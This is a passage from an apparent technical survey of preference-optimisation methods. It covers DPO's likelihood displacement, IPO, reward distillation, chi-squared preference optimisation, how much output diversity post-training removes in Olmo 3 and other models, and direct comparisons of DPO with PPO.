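Razin et al. (2024) trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback preference pairs with different CHES scores. To compute this score, they sum the hidden representations of each response's tokens, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. The preferred responses' log probability fell more in sets with higher scores, and rose in those with the lowest. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict these changes. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, because inner products between hidden representations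 are nearly always positive in current models, so extra tokens in the rejected response increase the score's first term.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one preference pair changes the probability of related responses in other pairs, and suggests this as a further cause of displacement.

### How displacement can undo safety training

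Razin and colleagues tested the consequences by training two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. Before training, each model wrote two responses to every request. A classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both responses had the same label, a reward model ranked them.

DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out requests. The training data did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result.

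The likely explanation is that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another resembles training it to prefer "No" to "Never". Training only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal also lowered the refusal rate.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again above that. Training on a separate set of responses, written by various models and labelled by people, also avoided likelihood displacement. However, filtering discards most of the data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes likelihood displacement as a critical issue, and proposes using ambiguous pairs as indirect evidence about the objective instead of training on them with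 a DPO-type loss.

These experiments used small models and data with an unusually large share of similar pairs. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

### Why some decline is expected

The average probability of preferred responses can fall even when a policy improves. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, so these responses resemble its output. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the average log ratio for preferred responses is then approximately $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. This value is zero at the start of training and negative for any policy that differs from the reference.

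For example, suppose the reference policy writes each of two summaries half the time, and the preferred responses in the data are split the same way. If a new policy writes the better summary 90% of the time, its average log ratio on those responses is $0.5\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.5\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx -0.51$, although the policy is clearly better.

Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates again rose and then fell as this divergence increased. They concluded that some decline in the preferred responses' probability is necessary for improvement, but too much is harmful. The explanation does not cover every case, since Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models without supervised fine-tuning.

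Shi and colleagues also found that the best policies trained from Command R models had neither the highest probability for preferred responses nor the widest gap between preferred and rejected ones. A slightly lower probability for preferred responses was associated with more varied output and better results on open-ended prompts, while a higher one was associated with better recall of facts in two question-answering tests.

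Shi and colleagues identified two signs that the preferred response's probability has fallen too far, both based on the ten most probable tokens at each step. The first is a fall in the entropy of these ten tokens. Entropy rises at first, because lowering the probability of the preferred response's tokens spreads probability more evenly over the ten. With DPO and IPO, it later began to fall, often at about the same point as the win rate, which Shi and colleagues interpret as other tokens overtaking the preferred ones. The second sign is a fall in the ten tokens' total share of the probability, which happened with a version of SLiC while entropy kept rising. A policy in that state can produce nearly random text or switch between languages. Developers could use either sign to decide when to stop training.

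### Near-certain labels and IPO's fixed margin

DPO also makes the reward gap between two responses too large when all the labels for the pair agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap is 4.6 for a response that wins 99% of comparisons and infinite for one that always wins. In the infinite case, the optimal policy never gives the rejected response, whatever the value of $\beta$. Fisch and colleagues credit this argument to Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO as a remedy.

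Perfect agreement is common in preference data because most pairs have only one label. People might choose a response only 60% of the time, but a single label in its favour gives it a win rate of 100%. Although $\beta$ is meant to set the strength of the KL constraint, under perfect agreement it affects only how quickly training approaches the extreme policy. Stopping early can limit overoptimisation, but Fisch and colleagues note that a stopping point suited to pairs with similar responses may leave the policy undertrained on other pairs.

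IPO's squared loss is instead minimised when the implicit reward gap is exactly 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, this means the two log ratios differ by 10. This is consistent with the lower KL divergences that Rafailov and colleagues measured.

The fixed margin limits the gap between the preferred and rejected responses but does not stop the preferred response from becoming less likely. In the example where their log probabilities fell from −10 to −12 and −20 respectively, the IPO loss drops from 1 to 0.04. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement when they used IPO instead of DPO.

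Because IPO sets the same target margin for every pair, extra evidence that a response is best can reduce its lead. Suppose people prefer response C to B, and B to A. IPO can meet the target for both pairs by placing the responses one margin apart, which puts C two margins above A. If the data also include a direct preference for C over A, the target for that pair is one margin as well, and the best compromise puts C only 1.33 margins above A.

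### Training on a reward model's scores

Fisch and colleagues proposed *reward distillation*, which first trains an explicit reward model on the preference pairs and then trains the policy to reproduce the model's score differences. For a prompt and two responses, the loss is

$$\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big[\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the explicit reward and $\hat r$ the policy's implicit reward. If the reward model scores one response 1.4 points higher, the policy aims for the same gap. The gap is always finite and can vary between pairs. The policy still trains on existing responses, so it needs no reinforcement learning.

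To test the method, Fisch and colleagues treated one reward model as the ground truth and used it to relabel pairs of Reddit summaries. They then chose training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The reward model tended to score longer summaries higher, so the sets in which the shorter summary usually won were misleading.

When the longer summary won half the time or less, every version with distillation outperformed DPO and IPO. The best version generally used five reward models trained on data with different length biases. For each batch of examples, it distilled whichever model was closest to the policy's current implicit reward, and added a penalty for lowering the probability of responses that the reference policy produces. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from one reward model did best. Adding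 the penalty to DPO without distillation gave no comparable benefit.

The advantage was small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers had added no bias. The version with five reward models won 65.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, while DPO won 64.2%. When the two were compared directly, the five-model version won 49.7%, DPO won 46.9%, and the rest were ties.

Distillation reintroduces the explicit reward model that DPO removed, along with its potential errors. Like DPO's loss, the distillation loss depends only on differences in reward between responses, so training on a limited set of responses would still leave the others unconstrained. But the reward model can score any number of new responses without further human labels, which makes it easier to train on a wider range of them.

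### Protecting the preferred response

A more direct remedy for displacement is to add a supervised term to the loss that rewards the policy for giving preferred responses a high probability. According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron used such a term. In the refusal experiments by Razin and colleagues, it stopped refusal rates from falling but raised them less than filtering the data did. Shi and colleagues found that the term had little effect on performance unless it changed the probability of preferred responses, and that raising this probability too far could make the policy worse.

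*DPO-Positive*, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the policy only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives its loss for one pair as

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example of displacement, the implicit rewards are −0.2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. With $\lambda = 5$, the term inside $\sigma$ is $0.8 - 5 \times 0.2 = -0.2$, and the loss is 0.80. That is higher than the 0.69 at the start, so this change no longer looks like an improvement.

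However, the policy can still reduce the loss by making the rejected response even less likely. If the rejected response's log probability falls to −60 while the preferred response's stays at −12, the loss is only 0.02. *Rethinking DPO* argues more generally that the loss still reaches its optimum when the rejected response has zero probability and the preferred one has any probability above zero. It also reports that rejected responses heavily influence DPO-Positive, as they do DPO, and that this can make out-of-distribution responses more likely.

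### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation when data are limited. They propose adding a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*, which grows much faster when a policy favours responses that are rare under the reference policy. It is closely related to the *coverage coefficient*

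$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

which equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 0.01% has a KL divergence of only 9.2 but a coverage coefficient of 10,000.

The coefficient $C$ limits how much larger a learned reward's average error can be on the new policy's responses than on the reference policy's. This error grows at most roughly with the square root of $C$. With a coefficient of 10,000, a reward that is accurate on the training data could have errors about 100 times as large on the new policy's responses. Penalising $C$ therefore discourages the policy from favouring responses whose high rewards the data do not support.

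The method, *chi-squared preference optimisation*, replaces $\log z$ in DPO's loss with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability ratio. The $z$ term comes from the chi-squared penalty and $\log z$ from the KL penalty. In practice, the method also caps the difference between the two responses' scores. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty alone can make a response up to about $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With both penalties, the limit is roughly 11 times.

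Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four possible responses. With their parameter set to 10, the reference policy gives a safe response 50% of the time, a poor response 40% and two rare responses 5% each. The true reward is 0.5 for the safe response, 0 for the poor one, 1 for one rare response and 0 for the other. The data contain no comparisons of the rare responses, so the learned reward may confuse them. The table shows the results when it does.

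| Policy | Safe response | Overrated rare response | Other two | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.30 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 6% | 94% | under 0.1% | 0.03 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 62% | 17% | 21% | 0.33 |
| Chi-squared, $\beta = 0.1$ | 72% | 26% | 2% | 0.36 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO makes both rated responses less likely and gives most of the probability to an unrated one, so the example also produces likelihood displacement. A larger $\beta$ raises DPO's expected reward, but no value brings it above 0.34. If the learned reward happens to identify the good rare response correctly, the chi-squared policy earns 0.62 and DPO at $\beta = 0.5$ earns 0.48. The larger $\beta$ thus makes DPO safer, but DPO then benefits less from correct rewards.

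The general guarantee compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi'$. With $n$ preference pairs and a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall in true expected reward is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ limits the differences between implicit rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The bound depends on how well the data cover $\pi'$, the policy used for comparison. Known guarantees for DPO instead depend on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. Huang and colleagues also proved that adding a supervised term to DPO does not in general give the stronger guarantee.

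The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. The best $\beta$ depends on a coverage coefficient that developers do not know in advance. The factor $e^{2R}$ grows from about 7 when $R = 1$ to about 22,000 when $R = 5$, so the bound is of little use for estimating how many pairs a real model needs.

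The new loss does not prevent displacement on an individual pair either. When both responses become less likely, $\log z$ dominates and the loss behaves almost like DPO's. In the example with log probabilities of −12 and −20, the loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.37. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) continues the search in a wider family of divergences for ones that resist displacement and still give a loss that developers can compute.

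## How much diversity DPO removes

DPO policies overoptimise much as RLHF policies do, so dropping the reward model does not prevent that failure. To test whether DPO preserves more variety, researchers would need to train the same SFT model on the same preference pairs in two separate runs, one using DPO and the other fitting a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. As Slocum and colleagues point out, both methods have the same optimal policy, so any difference in variety would have to come from the training.

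Researchers would also need to compare the two policies at equal quality or at an equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because a policy that has hardly changed keeps nearly all its variety, whichever method trained it. Using the same $\beta$ in both runs is not enough, because real runs can stop at very different distances from the optimum.

### The closest match

Most comparisons don't meet all of these conditions. Kirk and colleagues compared PPO with SFT and best-of-n sampling, but not with DPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses the same data for both methods, but compares their performance, not the variety of their outputs. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) includes both RLHF and DPO, but apparently starts from different models, since its DPO runs use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and its RLHF runs seem to use a Llama model.

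Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it on the human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, using either DPO or a learned reward model with PPO or GRPO. GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. GPT-5 nano compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries. They measured diversity on 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles.

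| | SFT | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on news articles | 36.1% | 59.7% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Win rate on Reddit posts | 59.6% | 44.3% | 62.6% | 89.9% |
| Embedding distance | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| EAD | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Contradiction score | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 0.95 |

On news articles, the three preference-trained policies had nearly equal win rates, so their diversity scores can reasonably be compared. DPO removed about half of the SFT model's embedding distance, PPO slightly more, and GRPO a quarter. DPO kept more variety in wording than either, and its summaries contradicted one another less, which is desirable when they summarise the same article. PPO's embedding distance was closer to DPO's than to GRPO's, even though PPO and GRPO both used a learned reward model, so using a reward model does not explain how much variety in meaning a policy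 lost. On wording and contradiction, PPO and GRPO were closer to each other than either was to DPO.

The match is still imperfect because Karouzos and colleagues did not equalise the KL divergence. Their PPO policy also did worse on Reddit posts than the SFT model it started from, which they partly attribute to PPO's instability. A better-tuned PPO run might have kept more or less variety.

The amount of diversity DPO removed also depended on the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before it. When SFT used only news articles, none of the preference methods changed the embedding distance by more than 0.01 from the SFT model's 0.30. When it used both Reddit posts and news, DPO lowered the distance from 0.31 to 0.21, while GRPO lowered it only to 0.30. But DPO also had a higher win rate than GRPO in that setting (68.5% compared with 60.7%), so the two policies differed in quality.

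In another set of runs, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the news summaries, and every preference pair ranked its summary above the original. SFT on these summaries cut the embedding distance to 0.07, and DPO left it there. GRPO, with a reward model trained on the same kind of pairs, ended at 0.25 with a similar win rate (80.2%, against 78.5% for DPO). Karouzos and colleagues attribute GRPO's extra variety to exploration and the KL penalty. The penalty is a weak explanation if GRPO started from the same SFT model, as their description implies, because it would have pulled the policy back towards that model, which had a distance of 0.07.

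Training on the larger model's summaries also reduced across-input diversity. The trained model used the same template, beginning "The article discusses", to summarise articles about food trends, a Greek island and football. It had copied this template from its training data. The template appeared in about 10% of its summaries, nearly the same rate as in the larger model's, but in only about 0.2% of human-written ones.

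### Loss by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues also measured where diversity disappears in Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses and computed EAD, embedding distance, a contradiction score and the Vendi score.

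All the checkpoints come from one base model but were trained in three ways. The Think models went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning from two larger models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct models started from the Think SFT checkpoint and went through more SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, then DPO on about 260,000 pairs, then the same kind of reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

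The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7% | 93% |

These percentages understate DPO's effect on the Instruct model. That model had 62% of the base model's diversity when DPO began, so DPO removed more than a third of what was left, compared with about a tenth in the Think model.

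Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little diversity left to remove from the Think model because SFT had already made its responses similar. The preferred and rejected responses would then both be typical of the model, and the training signal would be small. They did not test this explanation, and the Think and Instruct models also had different DPO data. The Instruct pairs included multi-turn conversations and preferences judged by GPT models.

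A later training stage can restore some diversity. Instruct's second round of SFT recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that the Think SFT stage had removed, probably because its examples came from more sources.

The other metrics mostly show that meaning became less varied too. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective responses out of 16 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final models. Contradiction scores fell on most tasks, but EAD stayed level or rose on many tasks, so the final models often expressed the same content in varied words.

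Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without step-by-step reasoning, to check whether the reasoning itself narrows the answers. They report that this recovered no diversity. That is broadly true outside summarisation, but their per-task figures show a clear rise on all three summarisation tasks. On Reddit posts, for example, the final model's embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32. Its win rate fell from 38% to 13%, so some of the added variety probably came from bad summaries.

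### What the Instruct model gained in exchange

DPO's effect on the Instruct model's diversity varied widely between tasks, as did its effect on quality. In the table, a language model judged quality by comparing summaries with reference summaries, and stories and answers to value-laden questions with the base model's.

| Task | Embedding distance before DPO | After DPO | Win rate before DPO | After DPO |
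|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 0.22 | 0.08 | 20% | 95% |
| XSum news articles | 0.28 | 0.08 | 52% | 94% |
| Reddit posts | 0.27 | 0.20 | 72% | 70% |
| Stories | 0.28 | 0.23 | 93% | 97% |
| Value-laden questions | 0.14 | 0.10 | 84% | 93% |

On news articles, DPO removed about two thirds of the remaining diversity, but the summaries became much better. On Reddit posts, it removed a quarter of the diversity, and the win rate did not rise. The stories had already lost about half of the base model's diversity before DPO began.

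### Fewer wrong answers or narrower right ones

A model can lose variety because it makes fewer mistakes or because its correct answers become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring embedding distance among all responses and among only the correct ones. Removing errors cannot explain a fall in distance among correct responses. They estimate that 83% of the loss of variety on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, came from correct answers becoming more alike. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics and less than 10% for HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

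For MBPP, another programming test, the paper reports that 38% of the loss remained after incorrect responses were removed, but its measurements for the final models imply about 62%. Between the base model and the final Instruct model, the distance fell by 0.222 among all responses and by 0.138 among correct ones. Both percentages are approximate because the correct-only score requires at least two correct responses to a prompt, and the base model often had fewer.

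The table uses the same measurements to show the DPO stage alone. It gives the Instruct model's accuracy, and the embedding distance among its correct responses, immediately before and after DPO.

| Task | Accuracy before DPO | After DPO | Distance among correct responses before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73% | 77% | 0.098 | 0.137 |
| MATH, algebra | 56% | 51% | 0.110 | 0.067 |
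| MATH, geometry | 26% | 23% | 0.140 | 0.082 |
| IFEval | 79% | 79% | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| HumanEval | 63% | 73% | 0.109 | 0.095 |
| MBPP | 32% | 33% | 0.098 | 0.059 |

On algebra and geometry, DPO made the correct responses much more alike while accuracy fell, so removing errors cannot explain the loss of diversity. On GSM8K, DPO increased both accuracy and diversity. The HumanEval result is less reliable because about 30% of that test's text overlaps with the Instruct model's SFT data.

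Taking several samples helps less when a model's correct answers are less varied. The final Think model solved 93% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, and majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, raised this by only 0.4 points. The base model gained 24 points from majority voting. Some of that difference reflects the Think model's higher starting accuracy, but models with equal accuracy also differed. On algebra, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without step-by-step reasoning both solved about 49% of problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from majority voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

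### What Olmo 3 cannot settle

The Olmo 3 results show that DPO can remove a large share of a model's variety. They don't show whether RLHF would have removed more, because no Olmo 3 checkpoint in the study went through reinforcement learning with a learned reward model. The reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, and in the Think and Instruct models it came after DPO. The two routes also differ in their SFT data, DPO data and sequence of stages.

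The 93% that RL-Zero retained is also weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models improved little. They scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model, and their stories beat the base model's only about half the time.

One RL-Zero model did improve greatly on HumanEval, solving 66% of problems. The embedding distance among all its programs was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41. Among its correct programs, the distance was only 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model and 0.11 for the similarly accurate Instruct SFT checkpoint. Most of the variety this model retained was therefore among its wrong answers.

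### The steepest drop in story writing

In their study of story writing, Peeperkorn and colleagues tested each post-training stage of two earlier models, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They used 53 prompts from a Reddit fiction forum, each with at least 50 human-written stories. The models wrote 50 stories per prompt, each continuing the first 20 tokens of a different human story. These openings kept the base models on task but also added some variety to every model's output.

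Both SFT and DPO reduced diversity, and DPO reduced it most. The drop at DPO was clearest in *recall* and MAUVE, which compare the models' stories with human ones. Recall is the share of human stories that fall within the range covered by the model's stories. MAUVE compares the two sets as distributions, so either poor quality or a lack of variety can lower it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which came after DPO, had little further effect.

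Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, also found that diversity declined at every stage of OLMo 2 7B, from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning. Their metric is based on how well a separate base model can predict a response after reading the others. Repetitive responses make the last one easy to predict, which lowers the score. The score also falls if each response becomes more predictable by itself, so it does not measure only the differences between responses. In one test with artificial examples, the metric scored scrambled text above coherent text with the same number of underlying ideas.

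In the Olmo 3 results for story writing, by contrast, SFT removed 56% of the base model's diversity in the Think model and 49% in the Instruct model, while DPO removed only 6% and 9%. Both studies used prompts from the same Reddit dataset, but the model generations, training data and metrics differed. DPO may therefore remove more diversity than any other training stage in one model family but little in another. Neither study included a comparable model trained with RLHF, so neither shows that DPO narrows outputs more than RLHF does.

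### Counting only the good outputs

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured *effective semantic diversity*, which counts variety only among outputs of sufficient quality, because random strings are varied but useless. They compared base, SFT and preference-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, including the openly documented Tulu series.

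For programming, they wrote 108 open-ended tasks that specify the input but let the model choose what the program does. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed on at least one test input. For fiction, they used 100 writing prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini judge the quality of the stories and how much their ideas overlapped.

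Preference-trained models usually had lower semantic diversity than SFT models on measures that ignored quality, but the ranking reversed on measures that accounted for it. In fiction, DPO models scored about one standard deviation higher than SFT models on effective diversity, which accounts for quality. In programming, DPO's own advantage was small and not statistically significant, although the advantage for all preference-trained models together was significant.

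Both rankings can be right because they measure different things. Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, 12 of them valid and 10 of those distinct. After preference training, it writes 24 valid programs, 15 of them distinct. The share of valid programs that are distinct has fallen from 83% to 63%, but a user who takes 32 samples now gets 15 distinct valid programs instead of 10. In Shypula and colleagues' programming tasks, preference-trained models likewise produced more duplicates among their valid programs than SFT models did, but they produced enough additional valid programs to make up for it.

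This also explains how Peeperkorn and colleagues could find a steep loss of diversity at the DPO stage in story writing while Shypula and colleagues found a gain. The first study measured how much of the range of human stories the model's stories covered. The second multiplied the difference between two stories by the quality of each. If both stories' quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the difference between them falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the score increases from $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.15$ to $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \approx 0.26$. It increases even though the stories have become more alike, because it includes the quality of both.

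The programming score counts a valid program and an invalid one as a pair of different outputs, so a model that writes 16 identical valid programs and 16 broken ones would score about 0.52 out of 1, even though it produced only one distinct valid program. Effective diversity also depends on the task. In the Olmo 3 results for algebra and geometry, DPO lowered both accuracy and variety among correct answers, so there was no gain in quality to offset the lost variety.

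The study does not isolate DPO from reinforcement learning either. Shypula and colleagues classified a model trained with DPO and then PPO as a reinforcement learning model, so their comparison of DPO and reinforcement learning models partly measures the effect of adding PPO after DPO.

### Narrowing without a learned reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards offers a way to test whether narrowing requires errors in a learned reward. Researchers often measure its effect on variety by how many problems a model solves in at least one of many attempts. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that base models outperform models trained with verifiable rewards when each gets many attempts.

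A model can become more accurate on a single attempt and still do worse over many attempts if it almost stops trying the one approach that a hard problem needs, as in the earlier geometry example.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces this effect during training. It compares how many training questions a model has solved, and how many distinct answers it has tried, with the base model's counts after the same number of samples. The reinforcement learning run finds new solutions more and more slowly, and it eventually solves fewer questions than the base model. This should not happen if the model learned about each question independently. The run also loses more variety on questions it has not solved than it does on average, which suggests that narrowing learned on solved questions spreads to the others.

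Removing the learned reward model is therefore not enough to prevent narrowing. The type of reward still makes some difference. The RL-Zero model trained to follow format instructions retained 99% of the base model's diversity, while one trained on code retained 88%. The effect of the same verifiable-reward stage also varied with the model's earlier training. On GSM8K, the Instruct model lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's during this stage, while the Think model lost almost none because it had little left.

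DPO also removed much more variety from the Instruct model than from the Think model, so the algorithm alone does not determine how much variety is lost. Differences in training data are a likely cause, but the Instruct model also had an extra round of SFT, and Karouzos and colleagues did not test the effect of changing only the data.

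## Direct comparisons of DPO and reinforcement learning

Several groups have trained the same model on the same preferences with both DPO and reinforcement learning, then compared the quality of the responses. PPO has usually done better, sometimes by a small margin, but DPO has produced better responses where PPO overoptimised or trained badly. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether a policy trains on its own current responses, which a version of DPO can also do.

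### Comparisons that PPO won

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B on the HH-RLHF dialogue data. A reward model not used in training scored the SFT model 0.532 on average, the DPO policy 0.611 and the PPO policy 0.718. When GPT-4 compared the DPO and PPO policies' responses, it preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties.

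The gap was wider on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Xu and colleagues labelled the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. In the table, helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, an existing model trained on similar data.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
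| The same, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| The same, then PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Extra SFT on safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Extra SFT, then four rounds of iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| Extra SFT, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The first SFT model was trained on general instructions from a different dataset, so its responses differed from those in the preference pairs. Extra SFT on the safe responses in SafeRLHF reduced this mismatch and improved DPO considerably. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but remained much less helpful.

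Xu and colleagues also tested programming, where the methods differed more. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems and PPO 22.4%. DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none and wrote meaningless fragments of code. However, PPO's reward came from running test cases, so these results are weak evidence about RLHF, where the reward model can be wrong. They do show that reinforcement learning does not always make a policy lose its rarer solutions. In a related test, where a problem counted as solved if any of 1,000 attempts was correct, PPO solved 21.4% of problems and the SFT model 12.0%.

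*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found a much smaller gap across a wider range of tasks. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington started from Tulu 2 13B and used five preference datasets, each cut to at most 60,908 pairs. They trained directly on the pairs for DPO, and used a reward model fitted to the same pairs for PPO. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The SFT model scored 56.8.

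| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It was 2.9 points ahead on coding but 2.5 points behind on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point advantage on safety came almost entirely from the models trained on Chatbot Arena data, where volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic responses. Training on that data lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO.

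The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. PPO also scored higher than DPO in a further experiment with Llama 3 8B, by 64.9 to 64.1, although a sentence in the paper says that DPO did better.

### Comparisons that DPO won

In experiments by Dai and colleagues, DPO beat PPO in 62% of comparisons, but the PPO policy was weak. Their standard PPO had no KL penalty, and its responses grew to almost the maximum length. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, PPO beat the initial model only 51% of the time after 79 training steps and 47% after 158. In the main setup, DPO beat the initial model 66% of the time.

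Dai and colleagues' own version of PPO, which discourages tokens unlike the reward model's training data, won about three quarters of its comparisons with DPO, so reinforcement learning itself does not seem to have been the obstacle. Adding a supervised term to the DPO loss raised DPO's win rate against this version of PPO only from 26% to 30%.

DPO also outperformed PPO and GRPO by a wide margin on Reddit posts in the experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, where PPO did worse than its own SFT model. Unstable PPO training cannot fully explain DPO's lead, because GRPO improved on the SFT model and still finished far behind DPO.

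### Tuning and the quality of the reward model

PPO has more settings than DPO, and poor choices can make it look much worse. Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO, with a batch size of 64, lowered the share of introductory APPS programming problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the training signal within each batch raised the share to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy, which loosens the KL penalty, raised it to 44.4%.

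On HH-RLHF, the same changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718. PPO scored well above DPO even without them, so careful tuning does not explain its lead. DPO can also suffer from too little tuning. Swamy and colleagues report that a long search for good settings gave their offline DPO baseline much higher scores than earlier papers had found.

A weak reward model can cancel PPO's advantage, and Shi and colleagues proved that DPO can do better when the reward model is the limiting network. But improving an adequate reward model may help PPO little. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one almost doubled the gain from choosing the best of 16 responses, from 5.8 points to 10.3. The PPO policy's average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly because it got better at mathematics. Another 13-billion-parameter reward model,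 trained on a mixture of datasets, scored 79.8 on RewardBench, compared with 61.0 for the first, but produced a slightly worse policy.

A separate reward model also lets developers train on prompts that nobody has labelled. PPO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 46% to 62% when it used the 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the test's training set. The smaller reward model did worse on prompts from outside its training data, probably because it misjudged the responses. Extra prompts can therefore be an advantage of RLHF or another source of reward misgeneralisation.

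### How on-policy data change training

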